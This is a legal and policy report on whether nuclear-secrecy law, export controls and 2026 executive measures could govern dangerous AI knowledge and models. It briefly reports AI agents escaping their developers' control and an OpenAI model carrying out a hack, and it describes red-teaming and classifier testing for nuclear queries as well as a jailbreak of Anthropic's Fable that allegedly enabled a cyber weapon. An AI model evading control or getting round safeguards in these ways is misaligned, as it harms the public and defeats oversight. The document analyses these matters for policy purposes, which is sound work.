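The Act punishes a person who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data. A chatbot is not a person in law, so a prosecutor would have to charge someone else, most likely the company that runs it, since the company's computers send the answer. The company could argue that the user produced the answer with its tool, as with a calculator, but that argument is weak if the model supplied physics the user didn't know.

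If a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, nobody sends her the model's answer. The developer only published the weights, possibly a year earlier. Reading the answer is not a crime, though she might commit one by passing it on.

The company's state of mind matters too. Zhang and Henderson think the government could show fairly easily that it had "reason to believe" the data would do harm, because developers discuss the danger in public. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to serious risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information.

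However, a company's general warning is weak evidence about a particular answer from its model. It shows that the company thought misuse was possible someday, but the Act requires reason to believe that someone *will* misuse this data. A direct warning from DOE, like the one *The Progressive*'s editors received, would be much stronger evidence. Treating general warnings as proof of guilty knowledge would also penalize companies for testing their models and publishing the results.

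The government would more likely seek an injunction than prosecute. It would have a clear moment to act before the planned release of an open-weight model, as it did before the publication of Morland's article. With a chatbot already in use, there is no single publication to stop, so a judge would have to order the company to change or withdraw the service.

### How could a company know that an answer is secret?

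A developer without clearances can't tell what counts as Restricted Data any better than the university physicist, who could neither check DOE's guides nor ask a cleared friend. She could at least submit her paper for review before publishing it, but a developer can't do that with a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot writes a new one for each user, who reads it immediately.

The answer may also be wrong, since chatbots often make confident mistakes. The definition of Restricted Data does not require data to be accurate, so even a flawed design might qualify. An official who told the company which designs were flawed would help it identify the sound ones.

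*Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the largest AI developers, describes this secrecy as a significant barrier. Without realistic information about threats, companies struggle to design tests or decide how much risk is too much. At workshops in 2025, the forum and outside nuclear experts avoided the problem by studying theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian plants instead of weapon design.

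The experts thought a malicious person's main obstacle was getting material, not knowledge. They worried more that a model could collect scattered public facts about a plant, its suppliers and its staff, and turn them into a plan for an attack. Most of those facts are not Restricted Data, so the Act would do little about that danger even if courts fully applied it to AI.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. Private conversations with officials may suit a handful of large companies, but Zhang and Henderson doubt these will work as smaller companies reach the same capabilities.

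### Does the Act override state laws?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for certain disasters, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons built with a model's help. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the bill's nuclear provisions even if he had signed it. They say the Atomic Energy Act already regulates information about nuclear weapons and has no "savings clause" to preserve state law, so a court could find that Congress had left states no room to regulate that information.

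The Atomic Energy Act leaves states some room to regulate AI models. Its section on cooperation with the states says they may still regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, though that clause is narrow. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law to the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium. By that reasoning, a state law that makes developers pay for harm is more likely to survive in court than one that dictates which nuclear facts a model may disclose. The Act would not displace state rules on biological or cyber risks, which it does not regulate.

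### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

So far, government and industry have handled the nuclear risk from AI models by cooperating. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, trying to get it to give dangerous answers. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they could recognize nuclear secrets if it revealed them.

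NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. They used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds.

NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* both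 reported the overall figure as 96 percent.

Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The proportion among real users must be tiny, so a low rate of false alarms matters much more there than in the test. The test included too few harmless prompts, about a quarter of several hundred, to establish that the rate is low. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, it raised false alarms, for example over discussions of news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations together, recognized these as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

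In Wired in 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the testing. She argued that a model that never learned sensitive nuclear material would have none to reveal, so finding none would not show that the examiners had asked the right questions. She thought a classifier based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be quite insufficient.

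Her objection is strong against any claim that NNSA's tests proved Claude safe, and outsiders cannot check the results. It is weaker against the classifier, which can screen for suspicious conversations whether or not the model contains any secrets. But the classifier does not determine whether an answer is Restricted Data, and no law requires developers to use one. It also works only if the company can see the conversations, so it offers no protection once someone downloads an open-weight model.

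### The order of 2 June 2026

The Act does not cover a model's ability to break into computers, the danger that most concerned the White House by 2026. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws in software, write working code to exploit them, and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), it gave agencies until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order involved the director of the National Security Agency, which sought power over private research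 on codes in the 1970s.

Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model before releasing it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access in their release plans. Developers could also work with officials to select "trusted partners", who would get the model early. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order gave no criteria for choosing these partners.

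The order rests on the president's power to direct federal agencies, and it gave those agencies no new power over companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing". The classified part is the government's own test, which officials can protect under the ordinary classification system. The order did not extend secrecy to the information in a model or to its developer's knowledge of how to build it.

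### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power against Anthropic, which had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* describes these as two versions of the same technology. Fable was for the general public, and Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, was for specialized uses. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

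*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

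Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

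### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China but had never sent one this broad.

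Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two legal authorities the letter cited and found that neither fit well. One was a regulation about military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other was a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

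Even if the models are controlled technology, the government must still show that someone exported them. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

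The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not count as a release, by analogy with ordinary software. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

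Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which also suggests that existing controls don't cover it. He separates three things the government might try to control, and the Atomic Energy Act would treat them differently from the export rules.

| | Atomic Energy Act | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Perhaps Restricted Data, if people can retrieve nuclear information from them | The clearest case, but for a model on the company's servers this affects mainly foreign employees |
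| Answers | Restricted Data if they concern its three subjects | Arguably controlled if someone needs them to develop or use a controlled item |
| Use of the running model | Not restricted in itself | Disputed |

A separate article in Just Security argues for controlling models' answers, because a foreign user can obtain restricted information from them without having the weights. Today's models can probably generate technical information that the arms export rules already restrict, such as code for guiding a missile. The June letter did not use this argument, and it named the two models without identifying any dangerous answers.

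Export controls also differ from Restricted Data in who may have access. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American, whereas the Atomic Energy Act forbids giving a bomb design to any unauthorized person, including US citizens. The export rules also generally exempt software that is already widely available, while Restricted Data stays restricted after a leak until officials declassify it.

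The most practical difference was speed. The government had to persuade a judge to stop Morland's article, whereas the Commerce Department withdrew two models worldwide in one evening by sending a letter. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the models' output was "informational material" of a kind Congress has protected from some sanctions. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a court to decide.

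### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government agreed to let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. According to the AZB, the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the license requirement if the company broke its commitments.

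Like the owners of SILEX, Anthropic needed the government's cooperation to do business. The SILEX owners had accepted secrecy in return, while Anthropic gave officials a say in how it released its products.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced milder government intervention in the same month. It delayed the public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

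Nobody has pointed to a statute that obliged OpenAI to comply, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order. His answer makes the voluntary arrangement look much less optional.

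The threat works only on a company that still controls its model. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that government action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the June letter could not have brought them back.

### The unpublished rules

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish the document. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* complained that outsiders would not learn which companies took part, how officials judged a model, or who the trusted partners were. The article acknowledged that some details could help an attacker but argued that officials could withhold those and release the rest.

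In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes that the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code. If so, it leaves out open models, which are the hardest for the government to withdraw later. Allen works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal agencies on 1 September.

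The White House did not at first rely on classification. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported that the cyber benchmark was classified but the framework was not. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson told reporters that just because things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

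In mid-September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. He learned almost nothing from them except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says it did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of what it withheld, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

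- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly as classified.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework. It withheld this as privileged.
- Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before its release. The government said it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists.

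The messages begin on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were approving customers before they had written down the rules.

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the White House implied in the summer. The national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. They may classify a record after someone has asked for it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. The letter also warned of "grave damage" to national security, which matches the standard for neither Secret nor Top Secret information. A judge might give the wording little weight, but the government would still have to show when and how it classified the document. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

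AI companies outside the 2026 framework cannot find out from any public document which models the framework covers, what a model must do to pass, or which law the framework is based on. Companies that deal with Restricted Data can at least read DOE's rule, even if they cannot see the classification guides.

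## What would a Restricted Data law for AI say, and would courts uphold it?

An AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would have to define which knowledge is secret. One recent proposal leaves that definition open, while another lists five kinds of research that cover most work on making AI better or cheaper. American courts would probably accept some limits on releasing model weights, but a law that made research papers secret because of their subject would be much harder to defend.

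### Two proposals to control AI research

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher use the Atomic Energy Act as a template for controlling AI. Mark is a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They examine two controls that could work together. The government would license the release of powerful models, whether a company publishes the weights or sells access, and it would classify the research that makes such models possible. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

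Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify AI research findings, even those made outside the government. Publishing classified findings would have much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher do not define the research they have in mind. In some passages they treat it as secret from the moment of discovery, and in others they say officials would decide what to classify.

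That choice would matter to a student who invents a training method at home. If the method is born secret, she may break the law by emailing it to a friend. If officials must classify it first, she can send it to anyone until they find out about it and classify it.

The second proposal does define its subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. A draft treaty on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research:

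- better methods for creating frontier models, if they make AI more capable or more efficient
- ways to train models on scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under Article VIII of the draft, an international agency would classify each activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and open it to the agency for review. Governments would have to prevent Banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The agency could revise the five categories as technology changed.

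This is stricter than the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the student with her library books do her bomb calculation but not share it. The draft also covers research that would advance AI even if the particular result isn't dangerous. A cheaper way to train frontier models would count even if its inventors only wanted a better translation program. However, Article VIII does not require Controlled research to be secret. The United States could not use such a treaty to avoid the First Amendment, because a treaty cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids.

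### What RAND recommends

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, examines how AI companies could protect this kind of knowledge from theft. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include ways to train a model, refine it after training, run it more cheaply or get better answers from it. The definition excludes chips, raw data, model weights and machine learning knowledge that is already public.

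Such insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power that AI needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Someone who steals an insight, rather than the weights of a single model, may be able to improve every model they build afterwards, provided they have the computers and engineers to use it.

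Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. Researchers carry insights in their heads, discuss them in meetings, and write them into code and documents stored on many machines. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The twenty experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

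Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, a company labels documents by sensitivity, divides its research into formal compartments and watches for disloyal employees. The fifth is meant to resist the most determined efforts of the most capable governments. Staff would need security clearances or an equivalent, could not work on the insights remotely, and might even live on site. Companies might need the government's help to reach the top two levels.

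RAND's study covers companies' own measures rather than regulation, and it neither favors nor opposes classification by the government. It also takes no position on which insights companies should protect. The "formal sensitivity classification" in its third level is a company's own labeling system and has no legal force.

The study still suggests what a secrecy law would require if it were meant to stop foreign intelligence services. Security at the fifth level resembles that of a nuclear weapons laboratory. A law could order researchers to keep quiet, but someone would still have to build the guarded facilities and clear the staff. The experts largely agreed that the highest levels would be expensive and would slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

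### What the law could cover

A secrecy law for AI could cover four kinds of information, each with a rough nuclear counterpart.

| Information | Example | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | A way to train a model with half the computing power | A method of enriching uranium |
| Model weights | The file that someone needs to run a model | The bomb itself, except that anyone can copy a file |
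| Evaluation results | A report on how a model's safeguards fail | The weaknesses of a deployed weapon |
| Hazardous outputs | A chatbot's instructions for spreading a disease | A bomb design |

The following definition, invented for this report as an illustration, is meant to cover all four. It copies the three-part structure of section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act.

> "AI Restricted Data" means all data concerning (1) the design or training of hazardous AI models; (2) the weights of such models; or (3) the use of such models to cause mass casualties or disable essential services, including ways around their safeguards; but shall not include data that the Commission has declassified or removed from the category.

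A "hazardous AI model" here means one that can substantially help a person cause either kind of harm. As with nuclear information, it makes no difference who produced the data.

### Four cases under the illustrative definition

*A paper on cheaper training.* A university team finds a way to halve the cost of training a language model and wants to publish it. The method would also work on hazardous models, so the paper counts as data concerning their training, and the team must keep it secret. By the same reasoning, the definition covers nearly everything researchers know about training large models, including old papers that anyone can download. The Act of 1946 covered knowledge that was mostly secret already, but an AI law would classify a science that is already published, and officials would have to declassify most of it the same day.

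A court could avoid that result by reading the first part of the definition to cover only methods used solely for hazardous models. That part would then cover very little, because developers use much the same methods to train harmless models.

*An open-weight release.* A company plans to publish the weights of a new model. If the model is hazardous, the definition forbids publication. The definition works better here than in the other cases because the weights are a specific file that the company can decide not to release.

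It is hard to know whether the model is hazardous. The company might test it and find no danger, and a year after publication someone might discover a cheap way to adapt it for cyberattacks. The weights would then fit the definition, and everyone who had downloaded them would be holding secret data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to cheap methods of adapting models, because small teams can use them to make publicly available models more capable.

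The definition also has an odd effect on companies that never publish their weights. Their customers could keep using a hazardous model because they never receive the weights, but the engineers who maintain it would be handling AI Restricted Data and would need clearances before going back to work.

*A report of a safeguard failure.* An independent researcher finds that phrasing requests in a certain way bypasses a hazardous model's safeguards. Her report is secret because it describes the method. She can't warn the public, and she can't even tell the company unless its staff are authorized to receive AI Restricted Data.

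The Department of Energy (DOE) generally treats the weaknesses of American nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which makes sense because an enemy could exploit them and the public does not use the weapons. Chatbots differ because the public uses them and a company can often fix a fault once it hears about it. Some members of Congress want more reporting of such failures. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for incident reports, independent audits and transparency, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A secrecy law could allow a researcher to reveal that a chatbot's safeguards had failed and restrict only the method that defeated them, but someone would have to separate the two in every report.

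*A chatbot's answer.* A user asks a chatbot how to spread a disease and gets usable instructions. This may be the most dangerous of the four cases, yet the definition probably doesn't cover it, because the answer is about a disease, not AI. A prosecutor could argue that the answer is data on using the model to cause mass casualties, but a biologist could write the same instructions without producing any AI Restricted Data.

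If lawmakers included a model's answers in the definition of restricted information, a paragraph from a library book would become secret when the model repeated it. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem because it restricts information about a dangerous subject, whatever tool someone uses to write it. To do the same for diseases, Congress would need to pass a secrecy law for biology, which it has never done.

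Lawmakers could fix much of this by restricting only methods that an official had found dangerous and by exempting most safety reports. But the information would then be secret because an official had decided so, and the law would lose the feature that distinguishes Restricted Data from other government secrets.

### Is software speech?

A court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the restricted material. The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein had developed an encryption program, Snuffle, as an academic project and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Federal rules on encryption required a license to export it. Bernstein argued that the rules kept him from teaching his method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it, and in the 1990s a federal district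 court ruled that his code was speech.

Mark and Scher read the later appeals court decision as declining to protect object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. They add that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, so *Bernstein* does not bind other courts.

Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them, read them and discuss them with colleagues. It probably does not protect weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that control what a machine does and that nobody can read as an argument. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, which makes its function harder to separate from its expression than is the case for most software.

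Later decisions have mostly favored the government. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that source code is protected speech but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld limits on software for defeating copy protection and on computer files for making guns. Another court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. These courts disagreed about whether the software was speech, but all accepted the government's reasons for restricting what the software could do.

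Those rulings would help the government stop a release of weights but would be of little use against the university team, whose paper consists of prose and equations. Courts were willing to limit software partly because the laws in question dealt with what a program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. A law that makes writing secret because of its subject is "content-based", and courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional unless the government shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A definition that covers nearly all knowledge about training large models would almost certainly fail that test.

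Legal scholars disagree about whether chatbots' answers are protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an answer as the speech of the person who used the tool. They cite Eugene Volokh, who emphasizes that people have a right to hear speech even when the speaker has no rights, as with foreign propagandists or the dead. They also cite Peter Salib's article "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech." If Salib is right, Congress could ban hazardous answers far more easily than it could ban research papers.

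### Prior restraint

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A "classic" restraint is an outright ban, such as Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive*. To defend one, the government must meet the Pentagon Papers test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. An "administrative" restraint is a licensing system. Courts may accept one if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government must justify each refusal.

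They put model licensing in the administrative group and the classification of research in the classic group. So even if a model is hazardous, the government would probably find it easier to delay its release than to suppress a paper about how to train it.

They think courts would uphold a ban on publishing AI research only if there were hard evidence of danger. As of September 2025, they had seen no demonstration that AI could cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear bomb. The evidence of danger has grown since then. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes recent security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. But those incidents involved systems that were already running. They do not show that publishing a training method would cause immediate damage, because someone would still have to use it to build a dangerous model.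 The government's case against Howard Morland's article had a similar weakness.

Mark and Scher suggest that the government might rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to justify limits on releasing models. In that case the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. The comparison is useful but limited, because the law in *Holder* applied to people who worked with the designated groups, and a company that publishes weights or a scientist who publishes a paper usually isn't working with any terrorist.

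The Justice Department's lawyers support their caution about research, having reached a similar conclusion about cryptography in 1978. Zhang and Henderson are more confident that the government could act against an AI model, but they are writing about nuclear information, which Congress has already restricted. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government should perhaps concentrate on later steps between learning the secrets and using them.

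A narrow law would have a better chance of being upheld, such as one that let a judge block a particular paper after hearing evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The government would still have to enforce it. As Mark and Scher point out, stamping research "classified" does not stop a newspaper from printing it, and a prosecution may force the government to reveal more of the secret in court. Officials often deal with leaks privately for that reason.

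### Authority from Congress

No agency acting alone could create a category of secret information that covers private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency must show that Congress clearly authorized it to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have pushed power companies away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

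Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine applies to AI, since private investment in the field passed $100 billion in 2024. They consider whether a president could instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government secure supplies for national defense. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order on AI that has since been revoked. The act might allow a president to demand information from AI companies or require them to fill government orders first. But Congress wrote it to obtain materials, and they think a president who used it to suppress research would face a serious risk of losing in court.

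Their conclusion that the government has no existing authority to classify sensitive AI research is too sweeping. Officials can already classify research that the government owns or controls, and they can impose secrecy orders on AI patent applications. The conclusion is correct for a private researcher who never applies for a patent.

A statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would largely satisfy the major questions doctrine, because Congress itself would define what was secret. But a definition broad enough to cover future discoveries would also cover a great deal of harmless research, which would make the statute harder to defend under the First Amendment. Congress could instead let an agency choose narrower secrets, but it would need to grant that power clearly, and the agency would have to write rules.

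Owners might also demand compensation. Mark and Scher note that the Fifth Amendment may require it if the government stops a company from releasing a model after the company has invested heavily, but they leave the question to others. The Atomic Energy Act offers little guidance, since it doesn't provide compensation merely because someone's information is secret.

### Months of rulemaking

An agency normally needs many months to issue an important rule. It sends a draft to the White House budget office, which can take up to 90 days to review it. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as long as 180 days if the rule is complex. The agency must answer the comments and send the final version back to the budget office for up to another 90 days of review. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the reviews and comment period together last between seven months and a year, not counting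 the time the agency spends writing.

If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Their total leaves out the budget office's final 60-day review.

These delays would be a particular problem for a rule that defined dangerous models by computing power. At the historical rate in RAND's study, the computing power needed for the same performance would halve in about eight months. A threshold could therefore be twice as high as it should be by the time it took effect.

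Agencies can move faster by skipping public comment on rules about military and foreign affairs, or when they have "good cause". In 2004 an appeals court let aviation officials use the good cause exception for security rules on pilots' certificates, even though they issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 11. But a district court blocked the federal mask mandate for travelers during the Covid-19 pandemic, partly because it found that health officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to avoid such disputes by exempting AI rules from these procedures in the statute.

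Their timetable is a stronger objection to licensing than to classification. When DOE decides that a new fact about weapons is secret, it updates a classification guide without writing a public rule. An AI agency could do the same once it had rules on clearances, reviews and appeals. But writing those rules could be slow, especially for private work, as the Atomic Energy Commission found with its abandoned rule on private Restricted Data.

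### The bills before Congress

Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would give the government more power over AI, but their main provisions would not make AI research secret. Senate bill 2938, introduced in 2025, would have DOE offer "standardized and classified testing" of advanced AI, according to the text on congress.wiki. The secrecy would apply to those tests.

The ATOMIC Act comes closest to the nuclear law. A member of the House introduced it on 27 July, and it would set up a program under the National Nuclear Security Administration to evaluate nuclear risks from AI (AIP, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data". If a chatbot finished the student's bomb calculation, officials could treat that as an incident without proving that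 the company had "communicated" anything. The bill relies on the existing category of nuclear secrets and does not create a new one for AI.

To protect American AI know-how, the BLADE Act would have the government publish a list of foreign entities that use distillation to copy American models, then impose export controls and financial sanctions on them (Nextgov, *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). The Act would not restrict what American researchers publish.

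Other proposals would control the models themselves. A House bill introduced after an OpenAI model carried out a hack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act hoped for a hearing in November.

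Anthropic has drafted its own bill. CNA reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. These conditions are much closer to the Pentagon Papers test than to the Atomic Energy Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

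Congress had passed none of these measures by mid-October 2026. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, after a campaign in which AI and data centers mattered to many voters. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what the new majority would do about AI.

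## Does the approach suit dangerous AI capabilities?

A law like the Atomic Energy Act would suit AI much less well than the Act suited bomb design. It might delay the spread of a few unpublished training methods, probably by months. It would do little about finished models, which are the more immediate danger, and it would hinder the people who look for faults in those models.

### The case for secrecy

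Suppose a twelve-person company finds a cheap way to train models that discover unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. It has never had a government contract, and it plans to present the method at a conference next month. Officials can only ask the company to keep the method secret, unless it applies for a patent.

Supporters of a secrecy law can argue that the Atomic Energy Act closed this gap for bombs by covering private information too, and that the gap matters more now. In 1946 the government already held almost everything worth hiding about atomic energy. Private companies now produce most of the important knowledge about AI, so a rule that covers only government secrets misses nearly all of it.

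Publication also can't be undone once other programmers have copied the company's method, whereas officials who wrongly withhold it can release it later. Judge Warren reasoned the same way when he stopped *The Progressive* from publishing. Mark and Scher add that governments tend to act only after a disaster. The United States, for example, set up the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They warn that waiting could be fatal with AI, because society might not recover from a disaster involving a system more intelligent than people.

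Even a short delay might be worth having, because software companies can repair the flaws that a model finds, whereas no one can make a city safe from a hydrogen bomb. If the twelve-person company kept its method secret for six months and used it to report flaws, banks and hospitals would be safer by the time somebody else worked it out. Six months is a long time in this field. Fist, Khan and colleagues put the doubling time for AI's cybersecurity abilities at five months in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

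The argument that publication is permanent is sound, but it justifies less secrecy than its supporters want. Harmless papers are permanent too, so permanence doesn't help an official decide which papers to stop. It is a good reason to hold a suspicious result for a few weeks while someone examines it, but a much weaker reason to keep a whole subject secret indefinitely.

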